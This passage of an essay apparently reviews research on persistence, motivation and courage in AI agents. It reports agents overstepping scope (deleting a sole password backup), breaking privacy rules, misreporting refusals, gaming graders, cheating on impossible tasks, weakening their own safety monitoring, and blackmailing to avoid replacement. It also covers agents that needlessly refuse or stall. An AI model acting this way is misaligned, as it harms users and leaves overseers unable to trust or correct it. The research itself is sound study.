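| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% | 6% | 2% |

With a questioning user, the rates fell almost to where they had been before the researchers added persistence, but it is less clear that the questions themselves were responsible. In the first three models, whose weights anyone can download, violations fell from 69% to about 48% with a user who gave no response or only said "Okay, continue", and to 42% with the questioning user. That six-point difference may be chance. In runs with a user, the agent also paused for approval before its first change to a file or database, which could account for some of the drop. The trusting user was clearly worse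 than the others for these three models, at 65%.

Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the user with an instruction telling the agent to keep a running record of its actions and the basis for each decision. Across the three models they tested, this reduced violations from 51% to 35%, while a user who asked questions reduced them to 25%. The instruction worked as well as the user for GPT-5.6 Luna but had no effect on gpt-oss-20b, which broke the rules just as often even though it kept the record in all 48 runs.

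The same persistence prompt helped on tasks that had permitted solutions. On ten hard optimisation problems, the three downloadable models submitted a valid solution in 79% of runs with the prompt and 60% without it. They made two and a half times as many tool calls with the prompt, and nearly all the improvement had come by the fourth reminder. A company that tested its agents only on solvable problems would see no reason to leave the prompt out.

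The results support the retry model's prediction that persistence increases rule-breaking, but they can't confirm its mechanism. The prompt may have raised the chance of a violation on each attempt as well as the number of attempts. An agent might read "don't leave it unfinished" as an order that outranks the privacy policy, and then the experiment would have measured obedience as much as persistence. The researchers note that they used a prompt to add persistence, whereas the model OpenAI described in July 2026, which kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around its restrictions, became persistent through training. Persistence from training might be more or less sensitive to rules than persistence from a prompt.

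The experiment was also small. The simulated users followed scripts, and only one of the four models was commercial. Most of that model's violations came from the storage task, where its violation rate rose from 0% to 69%. It never released the software without approval. Every model also runs with an instruction from the harness to keep working until the task is complete, so the baseline rate of 29.2% already reflects some pressure to finish.

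### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also take actions the user didn't authorise while doing a harmless task that it could have completed without them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such actions *overeager*. In one example, the user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied up. Two of the files are rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a company's passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

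The researchers ran 500 such scenarios on four commercial or open-source coding agents with six underlying models, for about 7,500 runs. They found that tests can miss the problem if the prompt spells out what the agent may do. On 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model never overstepped when the prompt stated the scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points, in a broader set of scenarios that also varied other features.

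The harness made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed 75% of tasks, compared with 70% to 74% for the other three harnesses, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out, which may have raised its completion rate. If the result holds, changing the harness alone can reduce overstepping without reducing success.

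*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found overeager behaviour on 19.5% of harmless tasks. The project generated its scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep on everyday requests.

*Over-persistence* means pursuing a task past the point where the agent should have stopped, asked or reported failure. It overlaps with overeagerness but isn't the same. The agent that deletes the password file isn't retrying after a failure, but it does carry on past a point where it should have asked. The term "over-persistence" can also be applied too broadly. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence might explain why two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

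### Knowing when not to act

An agent that never did anything would avoid all of these failures, so a test of judgement has to penalise needless refusals as well as reckless actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other version differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as missing information, a broken tool or contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

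The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after that reason had already appeared in a tool's output. Ruan and colleagues' small models also continued despite carrying information about their likely failure.

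The order of steps sometimes mattered more than the final decision. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it had refused. Models were not noticeably more careful when their actions would change data. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

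These results bear on the objection that opposite traits must trade off. If acting and holding back were two ends of one scale, models that were good at one would be bad at the other. Across all combinations of model and type of task, the correlation between scores for acting and for holding back was −0.25, so one score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly identical overall scores, but Gemini was better at acting (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude was better at holding back (79.0% against 65.4%).

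Some newer models are better at holding back and almost as good at acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly held back 22 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash, and scored only about one point lower on tasks where it should have acted. But in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Liu and colleagues conclude that progress in one ability doesn't bring progress in the other. Developers who want models to do both therefore have to train and test for each ability.

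More recent models may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is a Pareto improvement only if Astra is also at least as good at carrying on when it should.

Agents can also persist too little. *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests models as long-term personal assistants, attributes 18.9% of the problems it found to agents assuming, without evidence, that they weren't allowed to do something, and then waiting or stopping. Another 21.3% came from failing to take or adjust an available action. Making these assistants less persistent in general would probably have made their results worse.

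### Sunk costs

People often persist for the bad reason that they have already spent a lot. People with basketball tickets are more likely to drive through a snowstorm to the game if the tickets were expensive, although the money is gone whether they go or not. Economists call this the *sunk-cost fallacy*. When someone keeps investing in a failing project, organisational researchers call the same tendency *escalation of commitment*, and they have found it in cases such as Denver's airport and the Sydney Opera House.

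In a well-known experiment, participants playing a financial executive divided money between two company divisions after learning how an earlier investment in one of them had turned out. They tended to give that division the most when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated this with OpenAI's o4-mini model, which gave the least in that situation. After bad results, the model gave an average of 4.65 million of the available 20 million dollars to a division it had chosen itself, and 5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen. After good results, it gave about 14 million in both cases.

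Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and with both the textbook story and a new one. In people, having already spent money raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. According to *CogBias* (2026), however, Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that language models recommended continuing with failing projects when the question mentioned past spending. In Molinaro and colleagues' fishing game, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck with their first goal for longer than people did. A question about a failing investment looks like an exam question with a known right answer, and a model may give that answer without applying the same principle to its own unfinished work.

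Social settings also changed o4-mini's behaviour. When two copies discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one of them had the final say. In another test, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a 50 million dollar budget. This second result is hard to interpret because the prompt also gave the executive stock options tied to the division, a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. The model may simply have been playing a character who had something to gain.

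### When perseverance is rational

Grit can worsen people's results too. *Beyond Passion and Perseverance*, a review of grit research, describes experiments by Gale Lucas and colleagues that included some unsolvable problems. Grittier participants put more effort into those and completed fewer problems as a result. In another experiment, grittier participants were more likely to keep playing a game they were losing when they could have quit. USC Today reported that the trait can be hard to switch off and drew a lesson for pupils taking the SAT, a timed university admissions test.

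In *Grit* (2019), the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul ask when it is rational to persevere, and argue that willpower is only part of the answer. Someone who gives in to temptation can return to her goal the next day. People often give up for good because they have lost confidence that more effort will lead to success, and they may have grounds for this. An aspiring novelist's rejections are painful, but they are also evidence that she may not succeed, since most writers who collect rejections never do. An experiment in *Individual differences in exploration and persistence* fits this account. Grit was linked to persistence on tasks where carrying on depended on people believing they could earn the reward, but not to behaviour on tasks that depended on believing there were large rewards to find.

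On a simple view of rational choice, a person should switch as soon as another option has a higher expected value. Morton and Paul point out that someone who did this would hardly ever finish a difficult project, because most difficult projects go through periods when the prospects look poor. Refusing to reconsider doesn't solve the problem, because quitting is often the right decision, and a runner who never enters a race can't find out what she needs to improve.

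Their solution is the *evidential threshold*, which is how strong the evidence must be before a person changes her mind. Evidence about a distant goal is rarely conclusive, so they think reasonable people can set the threshold at different levels. Committing to a goal is a reason to set it higher. A student who is still choosing between subjects may drop English after one terrible essay, but once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam shouldn't convince her that she lacks the ability. She still responds to the exam by changing how she studies and keeping track of her results, and if she keeps failing, at some point she should sharply lower her estimate of her chances. On this view, delusional optimism is irrational even when it is useful.

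The right threshold also depends on how bad the consequences of failure would be. A student with little money who stays in a course and fails it might lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may have good reason to act on early warnings that a richer student could ignore. Morton and Paul warn that programmes that promote grit without considering such circumstances may do more harm than good.

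Other philosophers have proposed changes to the account. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) argues that it doesn't explain how a person's reasoning before she commits to a goal fits with her reasoning afterwards. Rioux (2022) suggests in *Hope as a Source of Grit* that a kind of hope can also sustain perseverance by directing a person's attention and making her more willing to take risks.

In the mixture of solvable and impossible tasks, one failure lowers the chance that a task is solvable from 50% to 44%. An agent that quit once a task was probably impossible would stop there and complete only 20% of the solvable tasks. With the small penalty per attempt used earlier, the best rule was to quit after ten failures. But an agent can arrive at this rule by weighing its chance of success against the penalty, without any reluctance to revise its beliefs. Morton and Paul want a higher threshold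 for revising beliefs partly because a person who believes, even briefly, that her prospects are hopeless may see no point in going on. An AI system that tracked its chances accurately and didn't act on passing dips in its estimate would need that protection less.

An agent in the NAVER experiment should stop when the only remaining way to get the store below its size limit is to delete protected records, which is forbidden. Weighing its chance of success, however well, wouldn't make it stop, because deleting the records would very likely work. It has to recognise that the deletion is forbidden at a moment when that one step would finish the task.

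## What motivation could be in an AI system, and how it is tested

An agent that leaves the protected records alone gives more weight to the legal hold than to finishing its task. In people, motivation settles conflicts like this. But an AI agent usually gets its goal from a user's request, and someone else may also choose its effort setting, as with Beam. So it is unclear what role the agent's own motivation would play, and whether a system with no motivation of its own could still achieve a great deal.

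### Goals and intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we can infer almost nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, places almost no limit in principle on which final goals it could have, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

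Bostrom argues that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily see that counting sand is pointless and stop. His first argument draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could believe that its counting was worthless and still have no desire to do anything else. Bostrom's conclusion could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, because a strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never form beliefs of that kind.

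The thesis has exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible. Cegłowski suggested that greater intelligence might reduce motivation. The thesis implies that this needn't happen, but it also allows for a brilliant machine that does very little. Training determines whether developers get a motivated machine or one that does little.

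Bostrom also separates having a reason to act from feeling an urge to. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence, because it can't work on the goal otherwise. Some writers call such tendencies "AI drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but few people would say they have a drive to do it. An AI bookkeeper could likewise search the ledger a fourth time because it has a reason to, without feeling an urge.

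The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that capable systems need final goals of their own. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he compares training with evolution. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so all of an animal's abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training adjusts a model's parameters to do better on tasks, and the model's own survival isn't part of the score. Drexler expects the result to be *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

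Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he states explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, but he denies that a drive to survive appears by default. He also grants that language models learn from text by people who want to stay alive and gain power, and that they may reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. He thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive.

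An AI system with no projects of its own can still work very hard on someone else's, so a lack of motivation need not keep AI weak. Drexler expects responsive systems to take on tasks as large as any that civilisation attempts. In his scheme, some models draft plans, people choose among them, and other models carry out the parts.

The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* takes the opposite view. One reader objected that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply was that he had changed the question, which was whether a system could do such things without wanting anything at all. Another comment suggests replacing the claim that language models don't want things with a more exact one, that they don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or harness gives them some. Drexler could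 probably accept that. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent that works for months needs stable preferences inside the model, or whether a goal written in its instructions is enough. It also matters whether a written goal could itself count as something the agent wants.

### What it takes to want something

According to the most popular theory among philosophers, a desire is a disposition to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this to *language agents*, which consist of a language model and a program that stores the agent's observations, plans and goals as text. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are all language agents. One agent, whose description gave it the goal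 of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on this theory, the agent wanted the party to happen. The sentence stating the goal functioned as a desire because the program fed it into the agent's planning.

*Interpretationism* leads to a similar result. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. To exclude things like thermometers, which one could also describe this way, the philosopher Daniel Dennett requires that the description explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The party planner meets this condition because without the goal nothing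 would connect its many conversations.

Both theories set a low bar for desire. On either one, an agent wants something if it behaves as though it does and would keep doing so in enough different circumstances, so a robust behavioural analogue of a desire would itself be a desire.

Timothy Schroeder rejects the dispositional view, which he calls the standard theory. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that a desire is defined by its role in learning. To want something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, so that getting it strengthens whatever led to it. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that the reward used in reinforcement learning comes from outside the model and changes its parameters directly. The model therefore need not represent the reward at all, even though this kind of training seems to fit Schroeder's theory very well. After training,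 the parameters usually stay fixed. On Schroeder's theory, a trained agent may therefore have no desire to balance the books, however hard it works at them, unless something inside it learns from success during the session. Drexler makes the related point that training a system to win a game doesn't make it want to play often, or at all.

The third kind of theory, the *hedonic theory*, makes desire depend on feeling: someone wants a thing if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that she has it. On this theory, if AI systems can't be conscious, they have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it conceivable that an agent could act purely from duty, moved by a desire that brings it no pleasure. They also imagine meeting an advanced alien species and suggest we could plausibly tell that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.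 Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief falls in between, because it counts dispositions to act, to think and to have experiences. A machine with only the first two would be a borderline case.

### Curiosity without the feeling

Curiosity shows how one piece of motivation might work in a machine. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares separate the work that curiosity does from the way people do it. The work is finding out things that later turn out to be useful. People do it by enjoying discovery. A machine could instead calculate the *value of information*:

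value of information = expected result after looking − expected result without looking

Suppose an AI bookkeeper is looking for a missing 412 dollars and comes across an unlabelled file. Finding the money is worth 100 points, there is a 4% chance that the file explains where it went, and opening the file takes 1 point of effort. The expected gain from looking is 4 points, which is more than the effort, so the bookkeeper opens the file. It doesn't reopen a file it has already read, because the expected gain from rereading is zero.

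People sometimes make valuable discoveries by investigating odd things for no reason they could state, where it seems that no calculation would have recommended looking. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could notice from past cases that investigating odd things is sometimes useful, and adopt a policy of doing so when it takes little effort. Such a policy might even work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. For example, students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

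They treat boredom in the same way. Their example is a machine that values only tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever. It would explore thoroughly and never get bored. It also would not give itself human feelings just because they are pleasant, since resources spent on being happy would mean fewer cheesecakes.

The argument shows that a mind does not need to feel curious to explore well. It is weaker as a prediction about AI systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. Calculating whether exploration is worthwhile is also hard, because an agent seldom knows how likely an unfamiliar file is to matter.

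Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a cruder method, which they call *intrinsic motivation*. It deals with tasks where the reward is so far away that no attempt reaches it, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce. The researchers add a bonus for meeting something new:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much novelty counts. In one common version, the bonus is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has visited its current location, including this visit.

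Suppose β is 0.5 and an agent has two doors to choose from. The first gives a reward of 0.2 on every visit, and the agent is about to go through it for the 100th time. With the bonus, its total reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The agent has never been through the second door, and the bonus for a first visit is 0.5, so it tries that one. If it keeps finding no reward there, the bonus falls to 0.25 on the fourth visit and to 0.22 on the fifth, when the first door becomes the better choice again. Without the bonus, the agent might never have learned what was behind the second door.

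Counting works badly when the agent sees through a camera, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Another version therefore rewards surprise. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the bonus is the square of its error. In a maze this works well at first, since new corridors are hard to predict and familiar ones are easy.

Then someone puts a television showing random static in the maze. Each dot on the screen is either 0 for dark or 1 for bright. The best prediction for every dot is 0.5, so the average squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. With β at 0.5, watching the television gives a reward of 0.125 per step. If the exit gives a reward of 1 and takes 20 steps to reach, that averages only 0.05 per step. The agent therefore learns to stand still and watch the static, a failure known as the *noisy-TV problem*.

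One remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions. The error on static is 0.25 both before and after watching, so the bonus is zero. This is closer to human curiosity, which fades when there is nothing more to learn. The value-of-information calculation would also avoid the trap, because nothing in the static could change what the agent does next.

A bonus of this kind produces a behavioural analogue of curiosity. During training it also serves part of curiosity's function, by directing effort towards the unfamiliar. But the training software computes the bonus, and developers generally don't supply it once the agent is in use. The agent then keeps a learned tendency to explore, which may or may not involve anything like an interest in finding out.

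### Whether models use the abilities they have

The other half of motivation is effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They call this *goal-directedness* and define it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

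A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

In the simplest task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set to build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure any of them as often as it liked. Each measurement was typically off by 10%, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. With five blocks, two chosen at random add up to 15 centimetres on average. Suppose the model's towers average 16 centimetres, but would average 17 if it measured as well as it could. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

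The researchers estimated how well each model would do if it fully used its abilities. They first gave it the measuring task alone and recorded its errors, then simulated a model that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it measured as tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of equal height, building those towers despite random disruptions, and doing all of this together. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each setting.

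Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job, and the length of the session did not explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them.

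Models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also roughly the same on a test closer to persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up.

The result of this behavioural test depends on the researchers having measured ability correctly. A model might measure carefully when that is its only task but forget to do so in a longer one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. It therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to check whether the agent represents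 its goal. Everitt and colleagues also measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers might skimp on measurements to meet that other goal, much as a person might to save energy.

They then tried encouragement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measuring ability allowed. Promises and threats seem to do even less. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested both on two sets of hard exam questions. Offering a model a tip or threatening it generally didn't change its overall score, although it did better on some questions and worse on others.

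A person works harder for a tip because she will get the money, but a model gets nothing. If offering a tip does improve a model's work, it may be because careful work tends to follow such offers in its training text. That effect would be a behavioural analogue of responding to an incentive, but the Wharton results show little sign of even that.

### Working for the grader

A model may do what its user wants because the user wants it, or because the model expects a reward from a grader. As long as the user and grader agree, both motives produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes experiments on OpenAI's o3 that separate these motives by changing what the model believes.

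The researchers wrote thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained a copy of the model on them. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model couldn't simply imitate an example. If *R* is how often a copy writes code in the first way, the measure of reward-seeking is

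R(grader likes it, users don't) − R(users like it, grader doesn't).

The researchers gave the grader and the users opposite preferences because early trials had been ambiguous. A model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake.

The gap in the grader's favour grew on 14 coding tests across the four versions of o3, whose training run included no safety training. The gap changed much less when the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. Later versions were therefore more responsive to the grader in particular.

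In a further test with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

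In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the grader rewarded the opposite, so someone who saw only the 9% result would have thought its motives had improved.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. A second comparison supports the main finding. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. On one coding preference, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, cheating raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

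These results come closer to a functional analogue of motivation than the block towers do, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its choices changed as a result. They did not identify which internal state was responsible. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Neither experiment shows whether grader approval is a final goal or a means to something else, or whether the model feels anything when it expects a high score.

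### Emotion concepts inside a model

Emotions motivate people too, and Anthropic has looked for something that plays a similar role in a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories in which a character feels that emotion. Then they recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes to produce its next token, as it read the stories. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern that appears more strongly when that emotion is relevant.

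The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "afraid" vector grew stronger as the painkiller dose a user reported taking became dangerous, though only the number in the message had changed.

To test for an effect on preferences, the researchers paired each of 64 activities with every other and asked the model to choose between them. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Steering with the "blissful" vector as the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 77%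 of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

In a test of more serious choices, Anthropic had the model work as a company's email assistant, where it learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderately strengthening the anger vector also raised it, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

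The results on impossible programming tasks bear most directly on persistence. The "desperate" vector was weak during the model's first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Strengthening the vector made cheating more common, sometimes with reasoning that read as calm. A functional analogue of persistence has to register failures and affect what the agent does next. The vector does both, but it pushes the model towards cheating rather than another honest attempt.

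*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small study of another model, reports a similar result. Gemma 3 12B chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on a single prompt. Steering its activations along a direction from calm to desperate raised or lowered that rate. Steering along the direction that most obviously marked the decision itself was not a useful way to control it.

Anthropic calls these patterns *functional emotions* and does not claim that the model feels them. Several critics think even the word "functional" claims too much. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions interpret a situation in its context and then reorganise processing across many systems at once. Anger, for example, changes a person's attention, memory and muscle tension together. On this view, a model that classifies a situation and shapes its next words does only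 a fragment of what an emotion does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that models have a limited but real emotional organisation, though it denies that this amounts to an emotional character.

One difference is persistence over time. Someone who is desperate at noon is probably still desperate at one o'clock. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, and they found no lasting activity that stored the assistant's own mood. But the model can look back at earlier text, and may keep track of an emotion that way.

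Williams adds that the model uses the same patterns for its own part in a conversation as for the user's or a fictional character's. A person in pain feels it herself, but an actor can keep track of a character's pain without feeling any. Williams also notes that steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of an emotion can't explain the effect. He thinks the experiments leave open whether such patterns are anything like pleasure and displeasure, or are instead preferences, judgements of value or part of a role.

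That is a serious objection to a felt analogue of motivation, but a much weaker one to a functional analogue. An internal preference that determines what the model chooses would be a functional analogue whether or not the model felt any pleasure. The best evidence for such a preference comes from work by Gilg and colleagues that Williams describes. They found a direction in a model's activations that tracked how much it preferred each of several tasks. Steering along this direction could make Gemma 3 27B choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. But removing the direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices, so it can be only part of the mechanism, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

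Han and colleagues may have found a signal for when to carry on. They trained a small model on a maze in which some squares gave a reward and others a penalty, then compared its activations when it ended on each kind of square. Steering the model towards the "penalty" pattern during ordinary mathematics made it repeatedly doubt itself and interrupt correct reasoning to start again. Steering it the other way made it more confident. The same steering worked on a copy that had never seen the maze, so the pattern existed before the maze training. Williams suggests that the pattern could represent the value of persisting with a strategy compared with switching, but considers this unproven.

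Ren and colleagues tested motivation more directly by giving models a command that ended the conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as less happy, though the link was strong in some models and weak in others. Williams offers a simpler explanation, that a model may have learned which topics are inappropriate and so both ends those conversations and describes them as unhappy. None of these studies tested whether a model would act to prolong a conversation it rated highly, or whether it would act to change its own internal state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

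### Desire and moral status

Whether an AI system feels its motivation makes little difference to what it can achieve, but many philosophers think it determines whether the system matters morally. On a widely held view, a being has interests that others ought to consider if it is *sentient*, meaning it has experiences that feel good or bad. Williams explains that, on this view, a system must have functional states resembling pleasure and displeasure and must also experience them consciously. Some philosophers treat sentience as one of several grounds for moral status.

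Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini approach the question through *wellbeing*, which is what makes a life go well for the one living it. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it consists of getting what one wants. Others list goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit a person whether or not she wants them.

If the dispositional theory of desire and the desire-satisfaction view are both right, the Smallville agent wanted its party, so a successful party was good for it and a cancelled one would have been bad for it. Interpretationism about desire has the same implication. Under the hedonic theory of desire, an agent that can't feel pleasure wants nothing, so nothing can be good or bad for it by satisfying or frustrating its desires. A combined theory like Schwitzgebel's, extended from belief to desire, would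 make the agent a borderline case. If desires depend on reward-based learning, as Schroeder thinks, the model's fixed parameters would count against the agent having desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent's wellbeing does not depend on its being conscious. Their example of the aliens supports the first step, that a being could have desires without our knowing whether it is conscious. The second step, that satisfying those desires does the being good, is harder to support, because one can grant that an unconscious agent has desires and still deny this. The agent's desire for a party was a sentence in its description, and a programmer could have changed the desire by replacing the word "party" with "funeral". It is hard to see whom that edit would harm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude only that the question of whether AI systems have wellbeing is open enough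 to require a dramatic reassessment of how people treat these systems.

The experiments on emotion vectors don't settle the matter either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the interpretation that the vectors show what language models have imitated and aren't evidence of consciousness. A model trained on human writing would need some representation of desperation to predict what desperate people write, whether or not it felt anything. Inferring consciousness from the vectors also assumes *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it. Ren and colleagues remain agnostic about consciousness but recommend taking functional wellbeing seriously as a precaution, because their measurements would help identify suffering if AI systems turn out to be capable of it.

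## Whether an AI system can be courageous

A bookkeeper who reports her manager's expense claims to the owner knows she could lose her job, and is frightened. An AI agent that sends the same report gives the owner the same information. Whether the agent acted bravely depends on what courage requires besides the act, and people have disagreed about that since ancient Athens.

### Accounts of courage

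In Plato's *Laches*, the Athenian general Laches defines courage as "a sort of endurance of the soul". Socrates gets him to agree that courage is always noble and that foolish endurance is not, so he narrows his definition to wise endurance. But Laches denies that wise endurance is brave in a man who keeps spending money because he knows it will earn him more, or in a doctor who keeps refusing a sick patient's pleas for food or drink. He also thinks that a soldier who holds his ground knowing that help is coming is less brave than an enemy who holds out without that advantage. Persistence is therefore not enough for courage, and knowing that one will probably win seems to reduce it.

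In Plato's dialogue, the other general, Nicias, says that courage is knowledge of what to fear and what to hope for. He therefore calls animals and small children fearless rather than brave when they walk into danger without understanding it.

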